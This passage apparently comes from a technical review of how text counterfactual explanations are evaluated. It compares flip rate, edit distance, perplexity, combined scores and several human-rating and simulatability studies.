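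The table compares the full method with two weaker versions. In one, T5 was trained on randomly chosen words instead of the words that most influenced the classifier. In the other, T5 had no such training. Size is the edit distance divided by the length of the original text.

| Dataset | Version | Flip rate | Size | Fluency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | full method | 1.000 | 0.173 | 0.981 |
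| Film reviews | random words | 1.000 | 0.257 | 0.958 |
| Film reviews | no training | 0.995 | 0.360 | 0.960 |
| Newsgroup posts (6 topics) | full method | 0.992 | 0.261 | 0.968 |
| Newsgroup posts (6 topics) | random words | 0.968 | 0.378 | 0.928 |
| Newsgroup posts (6 topics) | no training | 0.941 | 0.418 | 0.938 |
| RACE | full method | 0.915 | 0.331 | 0.981 |
| RACE | random words | 0.799 | 0.440 | 0.953 |

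On film reviews, training roughly halved the edit size, from 0.360 to 0.173, and moved the fluency ratio from 0.960 to 0.981. This is good evidence that the untrained version made unnecessary changes, but weaker evidence that training improved the writing. An unedited text has a ratio of exactly 1.0, so a text with fewer changes will usually be closer to 1.0, whatever the quality of those changes. The distance from 1.0 divided by the edit size is 0.11 both with and without training, so the gain in fluency is about what smaller edits alone would produce. On newsgroup posts, the same calculation gives 0.15 without training and 0.12 with it, so the changes themselves may have improved a little there.

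Small edits tend to score well on a fluency ratio with a target of 1.0, while a full rewrite in predictable language can score better on plain perplexity. Two evaluators using these different measures could therefore disagree about whether size and fluency conflict in the same set of edits.

#### Choosing from plausible words

McAleese and Keane compared five methods on short film-review sentences and on QNLI, where a BERT classifier predicts whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. HotFlip can replace a token with any other in its vocabulary, while CLOSS chooses only from replacements that a masked language model rates as plausible. Two of the methods are prompts from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, with GPT-4 Turbo as the editor.

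| Method | Flip rate: film | Flip rate: QNLI | Similarity: film | Similarity: QNLI | Median perplexity: film | Median perplexity: QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 653 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 489 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 139 | 80 |
| Direct prompt | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 277 | 69 |
| Two-step prompt | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 312 | 80 |

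On QNLI, CLOSS flipped more predictions than HotFlip while changing less of the text and producing lower perplexity, so choosing from plausible words didn't require larger edits. On the film sentences, CLOSS again had lower perplexity and flipped far more predictions, but it changed more of the text. Some of the extra changes may have been in sentences that HotFlip failed to flip.

McAleese and Keane say that more substitutions generally mean higher perplexity for methods that substitute words, which makes sense if each replacement risks breaking the sentence. In their averages for film sentences, however, CLOSS changed more and had the lower perplexity. For methods that use language models, larger edits go with lower perplexity on the film sentences, but Polyjuice and the two-step prompt have the same perplexity on QNLI despite very different similarity to the original text.

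#### Revising after the first flip

Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by having a classifier guide a language model's writing, as *iFlip* does. When Llama 3.3 70B edited film reviews, *iFlip* with written criticism flipped more predictions than a single attempt and raised semantic similarity to the original from 0.868 to 0.895, while perplexity rose only from 34.9 to 36.9. It also flipped more predictions on SNLI premises, but similarity fell from 0.903 to 0.821 and perplexity rose from 41.5 to 69.5. The SNLI edits were therefore both further from the original and less fluent, so *iFlip* did not trade similarity for fluency.

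The researchers also had OLMo 2 7B continue revising after an edit had already flipped the prediction. They say this makes the text more fluent but usually involves more extensive edits. Perplexity fell in 18 of 24 comparisons. On film reviews, average semantic similarity also fell, from 0.81 to 0.77. But on news articles, average perplexity fell from about 45 to 39 while similarity stayed near 0.50. Semantic similarity can miss changes in wording, so the later edits may have been larger even though these results don't show it.

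The training in *Macro* improved the flip rate and perplexity and raised average semantic similarity by 3.13%. But it also increased edit distance in 22 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and language, including all eight in Chinese. Some of this increase is harmless, because the untrained models often returned the original text unchanged, which gives an edit distance of zero.

The paper also tests a simpler method that trains the model only on good edits, without bad ones to avoid. This method gave lower perplexity than *Macro* in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, while *Macro* gave higher similarity in seven. The untrained models had higher perplexity than models trained either way. Perhaps both methods removed faults that hurt both measures, and choosing between the methods then became more of a trade-off between perplexity and similarity.

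In the paper's translation baseline, an extreme case, Gemma 3 4B wrote each counterfactual in English and then translated it into the target language. In German, perplexity on general topics fell from 28.5 to 12.0, but the average edit distance was more than seven times the length of the original text. Judged by perplexity alone, these texts would rank above every other German version from that model.

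### Combining the measures

An evaluator can start by removing every method that another method dominates, meaning the other method is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining methods form the Pareto front.

On CEval's film reviews, MiCE dominates GBDA and the crowd workers dominate the experts when the measures are flip rate, distance and perplexity. That leaves MiCE, CREST, Llama 2 and the crowd workers undominated. CREST is in this group only because it flipped 71% of predictions, against 70% for Llama 2, and made slightly smaller edits. These differences may be noise. If text quality replaces perplexity, CREST is dominated, and the experts no longer are because their text quality score was 0.03 higher than the crowd workers'.

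A Pareto front doesn't determine which of the methods on it to use, and it covers only the measures used to build it. Wang and colleagues report that *iFlip* is often on the front for semantic similarity and flip rate, but their plot leaves out fluency. A front can still help in choosing a setting, such as the number of revision rounds. They found that similarity fell faster after the fourth round, and suggest stopping after three or four when staying close to the original text matters.

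#### Weighted scores

A weighted score produces a single winner. *Macro* uses one to rank candidate edits during training:

$$R = w_{\text{flip}} R_{\text{flip}} + w_{\text{aug}} R_{\text{aug}} + w_{\text{edit}} R_{\text{edit}}.$$

$R_{\text{flip}}$ is 1 if the edit reaches the target label and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{edit}}$ is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the original's length. For a successful edit, $R_{\text{aug}}$ measures how probable the target label is under the model relative to the original label. With only two labels, it equals the target label's probability. *Macro* sets the weights on $R_{\text{flip}}$ and $R_{\text{edit}}$ to 1 and the weight on $R_{\text{aug}}$ to between 0.5 and 2, depending on the model and dataset.

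Applying this score to the four successful edits in the worked example shows how much the third weight matters:

| Edit | $R_{\text{flip}}$ | $R_{\text{aug}}$ | $R_{\text{edit}}$ | Total if $w_{\text{aug}} = 0$ | Total if $w_{\text{aug}} = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 1.92 | 2.47 |
| E2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.92 | 2.52 |
| E3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.70 |
| E5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 2.07 |

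Without the third component, the one-word edits rank first. E3 ranks first once the weight exceeds about 0.48, so it would do so with any of *Macro*'s settings. If the goal is the smallest edit that flips the prediction, this component is therefore best left out when choosing between successful edits.

A failed counterfactual can also get a high weighted score. An unedited copy of the review scores 1 for closeness, so without a third component its total is 1, nearly as high as E5's. *Macro* deals with this by always treating exact copies as examples to avoid.

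Adding fluency is harder because perplexity has no upper limit and must first be rescaled. A common approach gives the best method 1 and the worst 0, but each method's score then depends on which other methods are included. For the four automatic methods in CEval's film results, this approach gives MiCE 1 for distance and 0.51 for perplexity, an average of 0.76. Llama 2 gets 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. If the evaluator removes GBDA, which had the highest perplexity, MiCE becomes the worst on perplexity and its average falls to 0.5, level with Llama 2, although neither method has changed.

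#### Thresholds

Another approach is to set a minimum standard for one measure and optimise another. For an explanation, this could mean finding the smallest edit that flips the prediction and is fluent enough:

$$\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \;\text{ and }\; g(x, x') \le \tau.$$

Here $g$ measures disfluency, for example as the ratio of the edited text's perplexity to the original's, and $\tau$ is the highest acceptable value. With a threshold, there is no need to decide how many changed words a given drop in perplexity justifies. High fluency also can't offset a large edit, because fluency beyond the threshold doesn't improve the score.

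The threshold can be arbitrary. McAleese and Keane's 30% limit for HotFlip and CLOSS allows three changes in a 12-token text but only one in a 6-token text, so it may be impossible to flip the label of a short sentence with two negative words. That may be one reason HotFlip flipped fewer of the short film sentences than of the longer QNLI pairs, although CLOSS did well on both with the same limit. Evaluators can check how much their results depend on the threshold by reporting them for several values.

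### Choosing measures for a purpose

An edit meant to explain a particular decision must flip the prediction, since an edit that leaves it unchanged can't show what would have changed it. Among the edits that flip the prediction, evaluators should usually prefer the smallest one that passes a fluency threshold, which rules out text the classifier would never receive. The threshold should suit the classifier's normal input, so a filter for social media posts needs a looser one than a classifier for news articles.

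Someone looking for bugs or weaknesses in a classifier can accept more awkward text, especially if attackers might send it. Relying on a single method is risky here because different methods find different edits. On average, GBDA's and CREST's versions of the same film review were 111 tokens apart, further than either was from the original. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend testing a classifier with several methods.

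For training data, consistency matters more than edit size. Changing a review's rating but leaving its complaints in place is a small edit that produces a confusing example, so it is worth changing more words to make the rest of the review match. The new label also has to be correct, and neither edit size nor fluency can show that it is.

Edits with a high flip rate, high similarity and low perplexity don't always make useful training data. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on original film reviews plus edits that OLMo 2 7B had made with different kinds of feedback. Of the six versions with a single kind of feedback, the one with written criticism had the highest flip rate (98.4%), the highest similarity (0.822) and the lowest perplexity (36.5). But a classifier trained with its edits labelled only 72.0% of human-edited reviews correctly. The version that used LIME, a method for finding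 influential words, had a lower flip rate (96.8%), lower similarity (0.805) and the highest perplexity of the six (52.8), yet the classifier trained with its edits reached 90.9% accuracy. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the edits instead, accuracy was about 91% with both kinds of feedback, so the gap may be specific to one generator or training run.

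## Whether the scores match what readers see and learn

Edits with better automatic scores didn't always make better training data, and they may not make better explanations either. Researchers can check this by comparing the scores with readers' ratings of the same edits, or by testing whether the edits help readers predict what the model will do.

### Ratings of edited text

In *Perceptual Models of Machine-Edited Text*, Merkhofer, Mendoza and colleagues (2021) collected 14,400 judgments of edited sentences from scientific abstracts and Reddit posts. Some of the six editing programs swapped a few characters or replaced one word, and others rewrote the whole sentence, for instance by translating it into Portuguese and back. The judges, who worked in AI research, compared two versions of a sentence and chose either the one that better preserved the original's meaning or the one that seemed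 more machine-edited.

The table shows how often an automatic measure picked the same version as the judge, averaged over the two sources. Guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Agreement on meaning (%) | Agreement on machine editing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance in characters | 82.7 | 75.0 |
| Edit distance in words | 81.4 | 76.2 |
| Cosine of sentence embeddings | 81.7 | 76.6 |
| BERTScore ($F_1$) | 82.2 | 76.9 |
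| GPT-2 score, sentence alone | – | 61.4 |
| GPT-2 score, with neighbouring sentences | – | 66.5 |

The measures of closeness did fairly well, considering that a single judge agreed with the consensus 90% of the time on meaning and 84% on machine editing, on questions that all the judges answered. Edit distance predicted judgments of meaning about as well as embeddings did. Measures of closeness were also better than GPT-2 at detecting machine editing, perhaps because the programs that changed the most text often wrote the worst sentences. One rewriting program won only 6% to 7% of its comparisons on meaning and 11% to 20% on machine editing, so a measure could do well partly by detecting that program's heavy rewrites.

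None of these programs was designed to change a label. Agreement may be lower for counterfactuals, since Babakov and colleagues found that measures of content preservation matched human ratings less well when the rewriting changed sentiment.

When one of the two versions was the unedited original, GPT-2's ranking matched the judges' about 81% of the time, although always choosing the original would have matched 95% of the time. Given the overall rate of 61.4%, this implies that the rankings matched only about 54% of the time when both versions were edited, which is barely better than guessing. Evaluators compare two edited versions in this way when they use perplexity to choose between counterfactuals.

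However, the experiment put GPT-2 at a disadvantage. The character-swapping program chose swaps that GPT-2 rated improbable, and one of the rewriting programs chose the paraphrase that GPT-2 scored highest. The judges nevertheless found the swaps less machine-like than the paraphrases. GPT-2's scores might match readers' judgments more often on edits selected without it.

Madaan and colleagues had thirty annotators rate a total of 600 counterfactuals without knowing which method had produced each one. The annotators scored grammar, plausibility, fluency, change of sentiment and preservation of content from 1 to 5, and GYC beat a word-substitution attack on all five. The paper doesn't report a correlation between these ratings and its automatic scores, but it says that the attack can flip the label every time, which GYC can't. The annotators still saw more change of sentiment in GYC's edits.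 One of the attack's edits turned "I am very disappointed with the service" into "I am very witty with the service". The attack's low rating for change of sentiment isn't surprising, since the attack is designed to preserve meaning, but it shows that the method that flips more labels can be rated lower.

Instructions can also influence ratings. The guidelines for *iFlip*'s user study define counterfactuals by the model's prediction, not the true label. But they also suggest a low satisfaction score for changing "security" to "sports security", because the change is too minor to alter the topic. Raters who follow that example will give low scores to edits like E1, even though E1 fits the definition.

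### Correlations with ratings of counterfactuals

Direct comparisons between standard measures and people's ratings are easier to find for tables of data than for text. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals for classifiers of mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings of perceived accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The researchers averaged these into one quality score and compared it with seven automatic measures.

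Only the trust score correlated significantly with quality across all 85 counterfactuals ($r = 0.307$). This score is high when a counterfactual lies much closer to training examples of its predicted class than to those of any other class. The other six measures, including the number of changed features and the size of the changes, had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

The results also varied between datasets. For mushrooms, the number and size of changes had moderate to strong negative correlations with several ratings, and the paper concludes that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. But a rating of 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If the researchers didn't reverse it, people preferred more and larger changes. The overall correlations are weak either way.

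With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Every counterfactual came from the same method and flipped the prediction, so the study couldn't test whether people rate successful flips higher than failures.

In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict people's ratings of counterfactuals, rather than looking for a formula that matches them. They had 206 people rate 30 counterfactuals, such as changes that would lead to a higher income, on eight criteria. The models then classified each average rating as low, medium or high. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. GPT-4 reached 63% without training on the ratings, and Llama 3 70B reached 85% after training on them.

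In that test, Llama had already seen ratings of the same counterfactuals on other criteria. Most of the criteria correlate, so one rating helps to predict the next. On six counterfactuals not seen in training, its accuracy was 81% overall but only 50% for trust (whether people believed the changes would bring about the outcome). The researchers also deliberately avoided poor wording, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can imitate people's reactions to clumsy edits.

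*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) also analyses ratings by 206 people. Even without feasibility and trust, the other criteria explained 58% of the variance in satisfaction. The automatic measures in the study by Liedeker and colleagues did far worse, but the comparison is unfair because here the same people rated both the criteria and their satisfaction, and someone who likes an explanation may score it highly on everything.

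### Predicting the model's output

A reader can be satisfied with an explanation and still not know what the model will do. Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, the reader sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees the original input, its output and the explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input.

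Many outputs are easy to predict without an explanation, so researchers measure the gain:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}.$$

If someone can predict 80% of a sentiment classifier's labels just by reading the reviews, and 82% after seeing an explanation, the gain is 2 percentage points.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used counterfactuals as test questions rather than as explanations. A language model answered a yes-or-no question and explained its answer in words, and readers then predicted the model's answer to a changed version of the question. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The changed version added the assumption that the Oscars have the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

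Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. They worked from 50 original questions, each changed in seven ways. Language models wrote three of the seven sets of changed questions, and the other four used specific kinds of edit. Edit distance in the table is counted in words and divided by length.

| Changed questions | Flip rate (%) | Edit distance | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) |
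|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 49.7 | 0.78 | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 52.5 | 0.71 | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 51.7 | 0.63 | 58 | 58 |
| Different assumption ("if …") | 53.4 | 1.48 | 36 | 40 |
| Added facts | 34.9 | 1.26 | 76 | 82 |
| Key term replaced | 40.1 | 0.20 | 76 | 80 |
| "All" changed to "some", and similar | 39.7 | 0.18 | 82 | 84 |

The explanations raised people's overall accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth say in their abstract that explanations "consistently" improve accuracy for both people and models, but people's accuracy fell on one set of questions and stayed the same on another.

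Even the small overall gain is uncertain. The table's figures amount to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If people changed their answers to more than about 60 questions, a net gain of 15 could easily be due to chance. Everyone first saw the questions without explanations, so practice may also explain some of the gain.

Participants' comments show how explanations helped or misled them. An explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question. Another explanation, in which GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, misled a participant. The participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

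#### Gains and flip rates

Hong and Roth planned to relate the gains to the flip rate, but they do not report a correlation. Across the seven sets in the table, people's gains correlate at about −0.60 with flip rate and 0.32 with edit distance. With only seven sets, either correlation could be due to chance.

The correlation between flip rate and accuracy without an explanation is much stronger, at −0.91. People did best on the sets where the model's answer changed least often. A simple reason is that many of them predicted the model would repeat its first answer, which is correct whenever the answer doesn't change. A high flip rate therefore seems to make the test harder, but there is no good evidence here that it changes how useful explanations look.

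#### Language models as readers

Hong and Roth also used two language models as readers. The models' gains were much larger than people's, averaging about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 points for the stronger GPT-4.1. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose.

GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by about 17 points on average when it was given GPT-4's explanations. On the questions where it made a guess, accuracy rose by only about 3 points, close to the human gain. Most of the improvement came from guessing more often. Those extra guesses were mostly right, so the explanations helped, but the 17-point gain isn't comparable with the human one. Some of the published results are also impossible, because they include more correct predictions than guesses.

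The models were poor substitutes for the human readers. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same prediction as a person about 60% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 57%, compared with 50% for coin flips.

Other recent studies also use a language model as the reader, and their results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped a second model predict them, for every model it evaluated. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, with five reader models ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. Ordinary explanations did not improve the readers' predictions. Explanations from specially trained models helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the output.

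A text counterfactual passes the flip test only after someone has run the model on the edited text and confirmed that the predicted label changes. A reader can still draw the wrong conclusion from it about other texts.

### Minimal and natural edits as explanations

A limited search found no study that gives readers text counterfactuals as explanations and tests whether those with better scores for edit size or fluency produce larger gains. It also found no user study comparing minimal text edits with more natural ones. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) argued that the whole field lacked human ratings showing that plausible counterfactuals are the ones more similar to the original. According to Domnich and colleagues, the same paper found that only 21% of 100 studies of counterfactual methods included user evaluations, and 7% used them to compare methods.

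Some evidence comes from research on counterfactuals outside text. Liedeker and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer in which people learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. But the task was abstract, and "plausible" meant close to the data rather than well written. *Features of Explainability* (2022) found that people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones (27.83 against 22.79 on a summed scale), though it didn't compare different kinds of text edit.

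An experiment on text could show one group of readers minimal edits and another group natural edits of the same reviews. Both groups would then predict the classifier's labels for new reviews, because they would already know that the edits they saw had changed the label.

If the classifier relies mostly on ratings, readers who saw E2 would probably predict its labels better than readers who saw E3. But a smaller edit wouldn't always help readers more, because readers who saw E1 might wrongly expect the word "movie" to make the classifier label other reviews positive.
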